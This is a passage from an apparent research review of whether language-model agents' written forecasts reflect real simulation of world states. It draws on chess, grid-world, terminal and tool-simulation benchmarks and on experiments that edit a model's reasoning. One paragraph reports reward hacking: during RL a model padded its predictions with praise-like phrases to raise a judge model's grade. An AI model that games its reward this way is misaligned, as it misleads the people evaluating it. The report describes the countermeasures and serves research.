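The test may have been too strict. The models wrote each position in FEN, a standard one-line notation that includes a move counter, and they often got the counter wrong. If the whole line had to match, a correct board with the wrong counter would have failed. Still, DeepSeek-R1 found a legal move in 45% of blindfold positions but could write out only 5% of the boards.

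Newer models do much better on related questions. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, a test of when language models make false statements about a known world, include three kinds of chess question that bear on state tracking:

- **Short forecasts.** The model sees the board and has to imagine one or two given moves. It then says whether a king would be in check, or how many pieces would lose their last defender.
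- **Captures.** The model reads a list of 25 to 88 moves, with no board, and says how many pieces one side has lost.
- **Legal moves.** The model reads the moves of a long game, again with no board, and gives one legal move. The researchers chose final positions in which few moves are legal.

A chess program supplies the correct answers. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers for some of the models:

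| Model | Short forecasts | Captures | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 43.0 | 85.4 | 26.0 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning | 48.0 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning | 50.0 | 29.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 91.7 | 90.0 |

GPT-5.5 makes a great many mistakes when it has to answer without reasoning, but almost none when it can reason first. Reasoning models could write up to 16,000 tokens before answering, while models without reasoning had 256 tokens for their answer. The difference in mistakes fits the complexity argument from Nwadike and colleagues.

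Of the three questions, the capture question is the weakest test of whether a model tracks the board. The list gives each move in ordinary chess notation, which marks captures with an "x", so a model can answer by counting the x's in one player's moves without tracking any pieces.

The legal-move question is harder to answer without tracking the position, but a model could still guess. In the paper's example, the last moves show White's king going to d2, and it can legally move to five of the eight squares around it. A model that moved the king to a random neighbouring square would be right 63% of the time. Such guessing can't explain 50 correct answers out of 50, so GPT-5.5 almost certainly tracks much of the position.

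With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 rarely fails to find a legal move after a long game, but it gets nearly half of the short forecasts wrong even when it is shown the board. It may be answering one of the two forecast questions wrongly almost every time, perhaps because it uses a different definition of a defender. The score combines both questions, so it doesn't show whether this is the case.

None of these questions asks for the complete board, so the results don't directly update the 5% and 1% figures from *ChessArena*. But they make it doubtful that those figures describe the best reasoning models of 2026.

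### Forecasts outside chess

Models have read about millions of chess moves in training, but *HalluWorld* also has grid worlds with less familiar rules. In these worlds, water carries objects, floods spread one row per step, and wet objects put out fires. Questions about causes and future states were the hardest category there for most models. GPT-5.5 got 25.3% of them wrong, compared with 0.4% of questions about what it could currently see.

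The results also varied a lot between models and levels. In one level, models have to predict which squares will still be passable after the flood has advanced several steps. Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors on it, while o3, which was nearly perfect on short chess forecasts, got 43.3% wrong. Forecasting well in one environment does not seem to guarantee forecasting well in another.

Reasoning increased errors here, although it helped in chess. Claude Opus 4.6 got 20.1% of the causal questions wrong without reasoning and 25.2% with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 19.7% to 24.0%. The researchers suggest that a longer trace gives a model more opportunities to invent intermediate states, but they did not test this.

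Reasoning models often made fewer errors when they answered questions while moving through the grid themselves than when they read a record of the same moves. The difference was up to 13.2 percentage points. On questions that required a long memory, moving through the grid could make them less accurate.

The terminal questions in *HalluWorld* come closest to the work Qwen's agent was doing. The model reads up to 60,000 characters from another agent's session and answers questions such as what the next run would have done if an earlier command had changed a different setting. GPT-5.5 got 0.9% of the causal questions wrong. But on questions that the session didn't contain enough evidence to settle, it was wrong 23.1% of the time, which includes giving a definite answer. An agent that does this would sometimes forecast confidently from a state it doesn't know.

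The 0.9% also needs some caution because GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and their answers from records of the session. A program does the marking, but nobody ran the alternative commands to check the answers to questions about what would have happened.

### Why written forecasts are hard to score

A predicted chess position can be checked against the actual board, but a forecast in ordinary prose usually describes only a small part of the next state. Forecasts that specify less are easier to get right. For example, "The mail will never reach Mailman" can be correct even if the model couldn't predict what error message will appear.

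*Qwen-AgentWorld* also scores models on writing the environment's entire response. On terminal sessions, the team's own 35-billion-parameter simulator scored 54.0 out of 100, compared with 46.1 for the model it was built from. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 59.2. These scores are grades, not percentages of correct answers, so we can't compare them directly with 78.3%. But they suggest that even models that can often say roughly what will happen are still far from predicting complete outputs reliably.

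Even a complete prediction need not match word for word. The team's grading instructions divide the content of an output into three types:

| Type of content | Example | What the judge requires |
|---|---|---|
| Determined by the session | The contents of a file the agent has just written | An exact match |
| Already in the environment | The installed version of a compiler | The right format and a plausible value |
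| Created at run time | A process number or a timestamp | The right format and a value in the valid range |

The first type can be demanding. In one session the model had to predict the number of bytes in a file it had seen several turns earlier. It counted the characters one by one in its trace, including line breaks, and got the correct answer, 53. For the third type, a predicted process number of 42731 is as good as the real one, 18204, because the session contained no information about which number the system would assign.

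The same problem is worse in environments with real randomness. Suppose a forecast has to name one next state exactly. Even a perfect model of the environment can then be right no more often than

$$A_{\max} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\right]$$

where $s'$ is a possible next state and the average is over the states and actions that come up. If an enemy moves to one of four squares with equal probability, the limit is 25%. A model that ignores the enemy and predicts only the player's position could score 100%. To compare forecasts fairly in such a game, we would need to ask the model for probabilities or score each part of the state separately.

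A trace may also contain more than one prediction. The Qwen researchers examined 129 traces in which their simulator worked out an environment's response, and counted 1,347 places where it wrote "Wait!" to reconsider, more than ten per trace. Anyone scoring such a trace has to decide whether to count a mistake that the model later corrects.

Exact matching is too strict for most of these predictions, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. When the Qwen team had Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 grade the same predictions of complete outputs, Gemini gave the highest grades in every environment and GPT-5.2 the lowest. But the three judges ranked the models similarly, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. So a model judge is more reliable for comparing two models than for measuring how accurate either one is.

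Judges are also easy to exploit when their grades serve as a training reward. During RL, the model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which raised its grade without improving the predictions. The researchers countered this by hiding the model's reasoning from the judge, requiring exact matches where the output was fully determined, and adding the checks with a program.

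For the 69.9% and 78.3% figures, the main text does not specify whether people or a model found the predictions in the traces and judged them, or how vague a prediction could be and still count.

### Accuracy compared with what?

The largest gap in the terminal result is that it has no baseline. Many commands work as intended, so a program that always predicted success would often be right. The Qwen team had a similar problem with its training data, where many turns are boilerplate, such as a tool repeating its input. In an early stage of training, the researchers ignored 95% of the text in the most repetitive turns because it taught the model so little. They also removed turns in which the screen did not change, so that the model would not learn to copy the previous state. They describe no similar filter for the forecasts in the agent's traces.

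If always predicting "this will work" would have been right on 75% of the same turns, then the agent's 78.3% accuracy is only slightly better than a fixed guess, and the untrained model did worse than that guess. If it would have been right on only 40% of them, the agent's forecasts contain a lot of information about the terminal. Reporting accuracy separately for commands that failed or had surprising results would help a lot in determining which is the case.

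The evidence from chess is stronger because the answers are exact and harder to guess. GPT-5.5 and o3 predict facts about the position one or two moves ahead with at least 98% accuracy when they see the board and can reason in writing. The best current models therefore meet the accuracy condition in at least one environment with fixed, familiar rules. They meet it less reliably in the grid worlds. For agents working in a terminal, we know only that most of the forecasts they choose to write match what happens next.

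## Does the forecast depend on the action, or does it restate the plan?

The 78.3% accuracy in the terminal and the 46.6% in Sokoban were both measured on actions the agents chose themselves. An agent that only restated its plan could score just as well, so a better test needs someone other than the agent to choose the action.

### Two ways to reach the same move

The earlier split of the probability of an action and its outcome, written with full states and without the task, is

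$$p(a, s' \mid s) = p(a \mid s)\,p(s' \mid s, a) = p(s' \mid s)\,p(a \mid s, s')$$

The first version starts from an action and relies on a forward model, $p(s' \mid s, a)$. The second starts from a goal state or an expected state and relies on an inverse model, $p(a \mid s, s')$.

Only the first version needs a forward simulator. To compare Down with Left before moving, an agent has to predict the results of both, including the one it will reject. An agent that works the second way doesn't have to predict the result of a bad move. It has to predict how successful games usually continue and identify the move that connects one position to the next, and it could learn to do both from transcripts of solved puzzles.

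The prediction $p(s' \mid s)$ does contain information about actions, but it mixes them together:

$$p(s' \mid s) = \sum_a p(a \mid s)\,p(s' \mid s, a)$$

According to Zhu, such a predictor implicitly averages over the actions in its data. If it is trained on expert games, it predicts what happens when an expert plays.

Rearranging the two versions gives the forward model in terms of the other three quantities:

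$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{p(s' \mid s)\,p(a \mid s, s')}{p(a \mid s)}$$

So a model with a perfect inverse model and exact probabilities for future states and for its own actions could calculate the result of any action it sometimes takes. For an action it never takes, the formula divides zero by zero, so the result is undefined. These are often the actions a planner most needs to check, to determine whether avoiding them is right.

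Some robots are designed to generate the next camera image first and then infer the movement that would produce it, which the survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) calls "plan-then-act". In one such system, Seer, the part of the network that produces the action receives only the current state and the predicted one.

An inverse model can also be much simpler than a forward model, as *Uniqueness and Complexity of Inverse MDP Models* (2022) points out. For example, on a web page with a live news ticker, a forward model has to predict the headlines, but an inverse model can ignore them because they don't help identify which button the agent clicked. *EnvRL* (2026) trains language agents on both kinds of prediction, partly because the inverse task encourages them to focus on what their actions can change.

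Zhu notes that if a model predicts a future state before choosing an action, the state may be impossible to reach, or several actions may lead to it. For example, if a Sokoban agent predicts the box on its target when getting it there takes four moves, no single move is correct, but a language model will still write one.

### Reasoning traces mix the two

The traces that Chen and colleagues ask for contain the current state, a plan, a predicted state and a final answer. If $m$ is the text of the plan and $\hat{s}'$ the predicted state, the probability of everything after the current state is

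$$p(m, \hat{s}', a \mid s) = p(m \mid s)\;p(\hat{s}' \mid s, m)\;p(a \mid s, m, \hat{s}')$$

The role of the last two terms depends on the plan. If the plan is "Down, Left, Down", the model can predict the result of those moves and then copy the moves into its answer, which is close to the first version. If the plan is only "get to the left of the box", the predicted board is a goal, and the model still has to find moves that reach it. Unlike Seer, the model has the plan in its context when it writes the action, so it can also follow the plan without using the predicted board.

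Chen and colleagues make the plan optional, and they also train one variant without it. In that variant, the model writes the predicted state right after the current one and the moves last, as in the second version. But the model may still have chosen its moves before writing anything, so the order of the text may not match the order of the computation.

In some games, working out the moves from the predicted state is almost the same task as working out the state from the moves. In one sample trace, the model solves part of a 4×4 Sudoku. The current grid has blanks in the first two squares of the top row, the predicted grid has a 2 and a 3 there, and the answer begins by placing a 2 and a 3 in those squares. Anyone could do either task here without knowing the rules of Sudoku, so we can learn almost nothing from an accurate forecast about whether the model came up with the moves or the grid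 first.

Their sample for FrozenLake is more revealing. In this game, the player must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and the prompt warns that the player may slip in an unintended direction. The sample trace contains a plan of three moves (Up, Left, Left) and a predicted board with the player on the goal. If each move had an 80% chance of going as intended, all three would do so only about half the time. The predicted board looks like a restatement of the plan, but it may also be the most likely outcome, in which case a good simulator that had to name one board would predict the same one.

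### How a forecast can be 90% accurate and ignore the action

Take the opening position of the earlier Sokoban example, with the player at (2,2) and the box just below at (3,2). The solution starts with Down. Imagine a predictor that always writes the result of this move (player at (3,2), box at (4,2)), whatever the agent actually does. The policy in this hypothetical case plays Down 90% of the time:

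| Move | Real result | How often the policy plays it | Forecast correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Player (3,2), box (4,2) | 90% | Yes |
| Left | Player (2,1), box (3,2) | 4% | No |
| Up | Player (1,2), box (3,2) | 4% | No |
| Right | Wall, nothing changes | 2% | No |

If $q(a)$ is the share of tests that use action $a$, and $T(s,a)$ is the real next state, the accuracy of a fixed forecast $\hat{s}'$ is

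$$A(q) = \sum_a q(a)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{s}' = T(s,a)]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the forecast is correct and 0 otherwise. On-policy, $q$ is the policy itself and the predictor scores 90%. If we draw the four moves evenly, it scores 25%. A real simulator would score 100% both times.

If the policy started playing Down 99% of the time, the on-policy score would rise to 99% even though the predictor had learned nothing. RL often makes a policy more predictable in this way, so when on-policy accuracy rises during training, as it did for Chen and colleagues, part of the increase could come from more predictable play.

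Accuracy can be misleading even when the test draws actions with equal probability. In a dead end where three of the four moves run into a wall, a forecast that nothing will change is right 75% of the time. The test therefore also needs to compare the model's accuracy with that of a baseline that copies the current state.

Researchers could get some evidence from existing traces by looking only at turns where the agent made an unusual move. The fixed predictor would always be wrong on those turns, but an agent that first imagines an unusual position and then finds the move that leads there would be right. High accuracy on these turns would therefore show that the forecast matches the action, but not that the model can predict the result of an action someone gives it.

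### Mental simulation or a policy's expectations?

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen team interprets its agent's forecasts as depending on the action, writing that training teaches the agent to "mentally simulate the consequences of a candidate action before committing". The training task supports this interpretation because the agent is given an action and must predict the response, which teaches forward prediction directly. The mail-server example also supports it, because the agent predicted that changing only the routing table would fail and then did something else, so that forecast can't simply restate the final plan.

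The team also cites a theorem that any agent that generalises across a sufficiently broad range of tasks must have learned a world model. The theorem gives us reason to expect a capable agent to have knowledge of state transitions somewhere in it, but doesn't establish what the agent is doing when it writes a particular forecast.

Chen and colleagues write that their training objective is "not a standalone action-conditioned simulator". What the model learns depends on the policy whose plans the forecasts follow, so they use the trained model as a starting point for RL, not as a simulator for the agent to query during play.

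The two teams studied very different models, so both descriptions could be right. Qwen's 35-billion-parameter model predicted the output of commands tens of thousands of times during training, while Chen and colleagues trained models of 3 billion parameters or fewer on traces in which the plan and forecast appear together. But a model that can predict a command's output when prompted may not do so while choosing an action, and the mail-server case is a single example.

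A more direct test would interrupt the trace. In the Sokoban position above, we could write "Left" into the plan, let the model continue, and see whether it predicts the player at (2,1). We could repeat this with the other three moves. Neither the 78.3% nor the 46.6% comes from a test like this. The best available evidence comes from using language models as simulators.

### Giving the model someone else's action

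In their survey, Li and colleagues describe the role of a text world model as "explicitly counterfactual", meaning that it predicts what would change if the agent took a given action. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, build a system in which one language-model agent chooses the actions and a second simulates the environment without access to the real one.

Long and colleagues also explain why checking the next output isn't enough. Deleting report.txt may print nothing, so "no output" is a correct forecast even from a simulator that hasn't recorded the deletion. The mistake appears only later, when the agent tries to open the file and the simulator still shows its contents.

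Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, therefore score the output and the state separately. Their test has 400 examples from 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds. In each example, the model receives:

- the complete contents of the system's records before the action
- a tool call, such as marking a task as completed
- the program code that carries out the call

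The model predicts the message the tool will return and lists the records that will be added, changed or deleted. A program applies this list to the original records. Config Match is the share of examples in which the result is identical to the real records after the call, so one wrong value makes the whole prediction count as wrong. Feedback Match is the share in which the predicted message is identical to the real one.

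The table shows the results for seven models with reasoning turned on. The records stayed the same in 100 of the examples and changed in 300.

| Model | Config Match, no change | Config Match, change | Feedback Match, change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 100% | 24.67% | 69.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100% | 24.00% | 86.33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 22.67% | 74.00% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 100% | 22.33% | 20.33% |
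| GLM-5 | 99% | 22.00% | 80.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 19.67% | 60.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99% | 19.00% | 65.67% |

A program that always predicted no change would get 100% in the first column, so the near-perfect scores there are less impressive than they look. The same program would get 0% in the second column and 25% on the whole test, where the seven models got between 39% and 43.5%.

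These models use the action in their forecasts. They correctly predict that a failed call will leave the records unchanged, and they often find the right change when there is only one. Only the tool call and its code show which record will be edited, so a model that ignored them could hardly be right this often. The models fail mainly at working out everything an action does. On a larger set with 100 examples for each number of changes, Config Match was 53% to 81% for one change, 22% to 39% for two, and 1% to 6% for five.

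The scores also fall faster than they would if the models had the same chance of error on each change. Gemini got 81% of the single changes right. At that rate, it would get five independent changes all right about 35% of the time, but it did so 5% of the time. Examples with more changes also seem to contain harder changes.

Some of these changes are impossible to predict. In one example, a call that checks a one-time passcode changes five values, including the exact time of the check. Without reasoning, Qwen's model identified all five but was 34 seconds off on the time, so it failed the example. In the runs without reasoning, 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes involved timestamps or other values created at run time. If we exclude those examples, GPT-5.4's score for three or more changes rises from 19% to only about 25%, so most of its errors have another cause.

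A common mistake was leaving out side effects. When a call also created a new record, such as a log entry, the models' failed predictions usually omitted it. The models did better when an action made many similar changes. For example, when one call blocked ten consecutive dates in a property's calendar, they listed all ten.

Other mistakes came from expectations about how such software usually works. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that a task could not be completed because it was "already completed", although the records in its prompt listed the task as in progress. When a call added three wildlife sightings that were more than 11 days apart, DeepSeek predicted that the system would reject them as duplicates made within a minute of each other. Three other models predicted that it would reject valid latitudes. The code contained neither rule. These forecasts describe what such a program might plausibly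 do, but they depend too little on the particular state and action.

Turning on reasoning helped little. DeepSeek's score on examples with changes rose from 10% to 19%, but no other model gained more than 2.4 percentage points. By contrast, reasoning removed almost all of GPT-5.5's errors on the short chess forecasts in *HalluWorld*. A chess move has few side effects, and a model that reads millions of games in training sees the same rules every time. In this test, the rules are new in each example and the model has to read them from code. Stronger models released since the test may do better.

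The gap between the last two columns matters for scoring agents' own forecasts. Gemini predicted the exact message in 86% of the examples with changes, but the exact state in only 24%. MiniMax's low feedback score comes largely from leaving out the structure around the message. The Qwen team compared its agent's forecasts with what the terminal returned, so a forecast could count as correct even if the agent was wrong about what its command would change.

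### Why trained simulators reach 99%

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report much higher scores in *From Word to World*. They fine-tuned two small open models to simulate text environments by writing the environment's response to each action. For training, they collected up to 70,000 sessions per environment with GPT-4o as the agent, keeping both successes and failures. For one further environment, which simulates calls to software tools, they used an existing dataset of 160,000 single calls.

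A prediction counts as correct if it matches the real response exactly and also correctly predicts whether the task is finished. The table compares the best untrained model in each environment with the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B:

| Environment | Best untrained model | Best untrained model with three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
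| SciWorld (simple science experiments) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.9% |

The untrained models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are far larger than the fine-tuned one. They probably did worse partly because they didn't know how the environment phrases its responses. GPT-5's accuracy in ALFWorld rose from 35% to 67% after it saw three examples, which can show a model the phrasing but can't teach it much about how kitchens work.

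Training only partly explains why 99% is possible here when the models in *EnvSimBench* get less than 25%. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 6,230 examples of the same prediction task, but it got only about 27% of the test examples with changes completely right. None of its training examples came from the 167 environments in the test, so it had to apply unfamiliar code each time. Li and colleagues' simulators were trained on thousands of sessions in the environment they were simulating, where the same few rules keep applying. They did learn more than particular rooms, since the ALFWorld simulator still worked well with new layouts and new types of room.

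The two tests also measure different things. Li and colleagues score the text that the environment returns, such as a sentence confirming that the player has picked up a mug. The model doesn't have to list every object in the house. This is closer to Feedback Match than to Config Match, and several untrained models already do fairly well on Feedback Match. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulator also receives a full description of the starting state, which can include the contents of a drawer the agent hasn't opened. Accuracy is lower in WebShop, where the simulator would have to predict unseen search results.

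These simulators take the action as an input, but they too learn from the actions of a particular policy. Li and colleagues tested how well a simulator works for a different agent. They let the agent attempt tasks inside the simulator, replayed its actions in the real environment, and divided the resulting success rate by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that plans made in the simulator worked as well as plans made in the real environment.

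In SciWorld, a simulator trained on 4,000 GPT-4o sessions had a ratio of 0.49 for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that makes more aimless moves. When a simulator was trained on the same number of sessions from four agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini, the ratio rose to 0.81. GPT-4o-mini succeeds at only 13% of these tasks in the real environment, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But the increase suggests that the first simulator was less reliable for actions that GPT-4o would rarely take.

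But more varied actions don't always make better training data for an agent itself. Chen and colleagues found that a policy did much worse after RL if it had first learned from random moves instead of its own.

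## Does the forecast influence the action?

A model can correctly forecast the result of its move but choose it for other reasons. To find out whether the forecast influenced the choice, researchers can change part of the reasoning, keep everything else the same, and check whether the action changes, which is the kind of test that Nwadike and colleagues propose.

In several recent studies, changing the written reasoning often changed the action, but the edits were mostly to the move, object or goal named in the text. None of the studies described here changes only the predicted state in a language model's reasoning, so the evidence that forecasts themselves guide actions is still indirect.

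### What an edit can show

Suppose a model in state $s$ has written a plan $m$ and a predicted state $\hat{s}'$, and is about to write its action. We could replace the prediction with a different state, $\tilde{s}$, and measure how much the probability of each action changes:

$$\Delta(a) = p(a \mid s, m, \tilde{s}) - p(a \mid s, m, \hat{s}')$$

If the difference is close to zero for every action, whatever plausible state we put in, the forecast isn't influencing the choice. We can't learn this just by reading traces, because a model that plans to go Down will usually predict the result of Down and then play Down, whether or not the forecast affects the action.

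An edit can also disrupt a model's behavior just because the edited text is strange. Good experiments therefore include a control, such as a neutral sentence inserted at the same point.

Even then, the result can understate or overstate the forecast's influence. A plan that lists every move can hide the influence the forecast would have had with a vaguer plan. If the new text names a move, the model may just repeat it.

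### Beliefs and actions in a grid world

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* combines edits like these with probes. Its agent, gpt-oss-20b, must collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a 9×9 grid. At every step it sees the whole grid and whether it has the key, but not its earlier moves. It reasons in text and then chooses Left, Right, Up or Down. The researchers collected 200 attempts containing 3,194 decisions.

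To separate errors of belief from errors of choice, they needed two estimates:

- **Beliefs.** Probes on the model's activations give a probability $\hat{q}(s)$ for each state the agent might think it is in.
- **Values.** A function $g(s)$ estimates how much the agent "wants" to be in each state. The researchers fitted it to the model's own choices, assuming that the model is more likely to take an action if it leads to a state with a higher value. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences from behaviour.

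The belief-action gap is the value the agent gives up by not taking the best action, given its estimated beliefs:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent took and $T(s,a)$ is the state it leads to. In an example the researchers constructed, the agent goes Right, which has an expected value of 2.47. Going Up has an expected value of 3.95, which is 1.48 higher. An agent that knew its exact state could expect 5.34, so uncertainty about the state reduces the expected value by another 1.39.

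The table compares the model's decisions after reasoning with those it made when it had to answer immediately. The last two rows are for states that were not in the probes' training data.

| Measure | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value lost through uncertainty about the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Probe finds the agent's exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
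| Probe is at most one square off | 95.5% | 60.8% |

After reasoning, the model's actions fitted its estimated beliefs better, even though the probes had become less certain about where it was. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to help by giving the model a clearer estimate of its position. Misjudging the state doesn't explain the gap between its actions and those beliefs, because in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right, the gap was still 0.514 without reasoning and 0.288 after it.

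The fall in the gap is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers fitted one value function to the choices made without reasoning and another to those made after reasoning. On new states, the first predicted 29.2% of the model's actions, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four moves, while the second predicted 45.2%. A value function that fits the choices better will make them look more consistent, so the better fit may explain some of the fall in the gap.

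The model may still track its position even though the probes become less accurate. The probes read the last three tokens before the answer, where the model may mostly be representing its choice. The model can also still attend to the grid in the prompt.

The simplest evidence of a gap between what the model can predict and what it does comes from three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall. When the researchers asked the model separately whether that direction was blocked, it correctly said yes each time, so it could have predicted that the move would achieve nothing. But three cases are too few to show how common this is, and the question may have made the model check something it hadn't checked when it chose the move.

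### Settling on a move halfway through

The researchers also measured when the model committed to a move, which they define as the earliest point in its reasoning after which its preferred move never changes. For each of 1,276 decisions, they cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points, added text that forced an immediate answer, and recorded the probability of each move.

In the median trace, the model committed to its move 49% of the way through. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace and 0.92 in the last quarter. The model switched its preferred move six times on average before committing.

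The model's preference also stabilised before the model announced its final choice. This was true in 752 of the 753 decisions where the researchers could identify a sentence announcing that choice, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

This matters for forecasts because many of them may come after the model has settled on its move. After commitment, the share of sentences describing the grid fell from 68% to 29%, while the share working on a solution rose from 25% to 45%. Pairs of coordinates also became about 40% more frequent, and a forecast in a grid world often consists of coordinates ("moving right takes me to (13,4)"). The study didn't count forecasts separately from coordinates that describe the present.

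A forecast that comes after commitment could still affect the action, because commitment is defined in hindsight. The forecast may work as a check that the plan usually passes. If it had shown the agent walking into a wall, the model might have switched to another move, and the researchers would then have placed the commitment later. In 8.9% of cases, the model switched away from its eventual move at least once more even after giving it a probability above 0.9.

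Corrections to the model's view of the current state don't explain most changes in its preferred move. At various points in 46 decisions, the researchers asked it six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of its six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 switches from an optimal move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

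So the model must usually have changed its decision for some other reason. One possible reason is a new forecast, since an agent can locate every wall correctly and only later predict that a route leads to a dead end. The researchers also wrote questions about the result of each possible move, but they left them out of this comparison.

### Editing the reasoning and the activations

To test whether the text itself affects the choice, the researchers took the prompt from one decision and attached part of the reasoning from another, in which the model had made a different move. They did this with 396 pairs of decisions and forced the model to answer each time. On average, the model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning a probability between 0.60 and 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they used. It gave the move from the original prompt a probability of at most 0.17. Telling the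 model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its answer in only 5.8% of cases.

A single sentence could have a similar effect. The researchers inserted one in which the model seems to double-check the grid and concludes that its second-choice move is right. The table shows how often the model switched to that move.

| Probability of the model's eventual move before the edit | Switched to the suggested move |
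|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the effect comes mainly from what the inserted sentence says.

This is strong evidence that gpt-oss-20b uses its written reasoning. But the inserted sentence names a move and the model has to answer immediately, so it only has to repeat what it just read. The borrowed reasoning mixes descriptions of the grid, plans, suggested moves and forecasts, any of which could have changed the answer.

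Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited them at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could detect how settled the model's choice was. Adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, as often as adding a random vector of the same size. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with activations from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

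The activation edits changed only the last 12 tokens of a trace that is typically about 1,500 tokens long, so the model could still read everything before them. The text edits replaced the whole trace up to the cut with borrowed reasoning. This difference makes the weak results from the activation edits less surprising, and it means they don't show that the model ignores its internal representation of the state.

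### Wrong descriptions and good moves

If a model's reasoning guides its moves, errors in the reasoning should lead to bad moves. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used RL to train small language models to play tic-tac-toe. Their best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, finds an optimal move in about three out of four positions. But in some traces, it gets the board wrong in its reasoning and still plays an optimal move.

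One of their examples is this position, with O to move:

```
O O X
X X _
_ O X
```

The model wrote that O should take the empty square in the middle row, that X would have to reply in the centre, and that O could then force a win. But X already holds the centre and has two ways to complete a line. O can block only one, so X can force a win. The model's move counted as optimal because both legal moves lose equally quickly.

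In a second example, X has the top-middle square and the centre, and O has the bottom-middle square. The model wrote that only one square was empty, when six were, and again chose an optimal move. However, any of the four corners is enough for a draw, so a random legal move would be optimal two times out of three. Neither example is much evidence that the model can play well without an accurate description of the board.

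A third trace is more convincing. Of the three legal moves, only the centre was optimal, because it won the game by completing the middle row. The model played it and correctly predicted a win, but wrote that the win would come from a diagonal. In a fourth trace, the model wrote that the board was full when it wasn't, and failed to block X's winning move. Nagar and Tan don't report how often a wrong description accompanies a good move, so these traces show only that this can happen.

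For their mechanistic test, Nagar and Tan made 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the position of one opposing piece. Each board had a single best move, which was different for the two boards in a pair. They ran the model on one board but replaced its activations at the answer position with those from the other. Jenner and colleagues used this method, called activation patching, to find look-ahead in a chess network.

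Replacing activations at layer 25 of 28 with those from the other board in the pair led the model to play that board's best move in 66 of the 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the edit. When the activations came from an unrelated board, the model played that board's move in only 12 cases. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 did not change the model's behaviour.

The model's choice therefore depends on information about the board that reaches the answer position late in the network. But the edit comes with only three layers left, so it may be replacing a decision the model has already made. The researchers didn't edit the written reasoning, so we can't tell whether the model got this information from the prompt or from what it had written.

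### Reasoning that doesn't affect a chess move

Some models reason without writing words. In *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026), a version of Qwen3-14B first learned to write explanations of chess positions, with sections on topics such as king safety, checks and threats. Further training gradually replaced these sections with "latent thoughts", vectors that the model feeds back into itself in place of words. RL then raised the model's share of legal moves from 48% to 61%.

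Kshirsagar changed the latent thoughts both before and after the RL stage:

| Change to the latent thoughts | Effect on legal moves |
|---|---|
| Replaced with one fixed vector, the same for every board | No detectable change |
| Replaced with random noise of similar size | No detectable change |
| Removed | Small loss |
| Replaced with zeros | Fell to 1% before RL and 9% after it |

A vector that is the same for every board can't contain a forecast for any particular board, yet it worked as well as the model's own thoughts. Kshirsagar concludes that the training improved the model's weights and that the model doesn't use the thoughts as a scratchpad. The collapse with zeros probably has a different cause, such as an input unlike anything in the model's training data.

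This shows that a model can produce reasoning steps without using their content. We can conclude less about forecasts, because there is no evidence that these vectors ever contained one. Even at the end of training, the model made an illegal move 39% of the time, so it may have had few accurate forecasts to use.

In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini choose a move in each of 200 endgame puzzles and write an explanation of its choice. Parfenova then removed the names of moves from the explanations and asked other models to work out which move GPT-4.1-mini had chosen. The table shows how often their first guess was right on 50 of the puzzles.

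| Information given | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Board and explanation, with moves removed | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Without the names of the moves, the explanations added little help beyond the board position. Explanations that contained the real reasons for a move might have helped more. But both models are poor at chess and often failed to name any move, so they may have missed information that a stronger player would have used.

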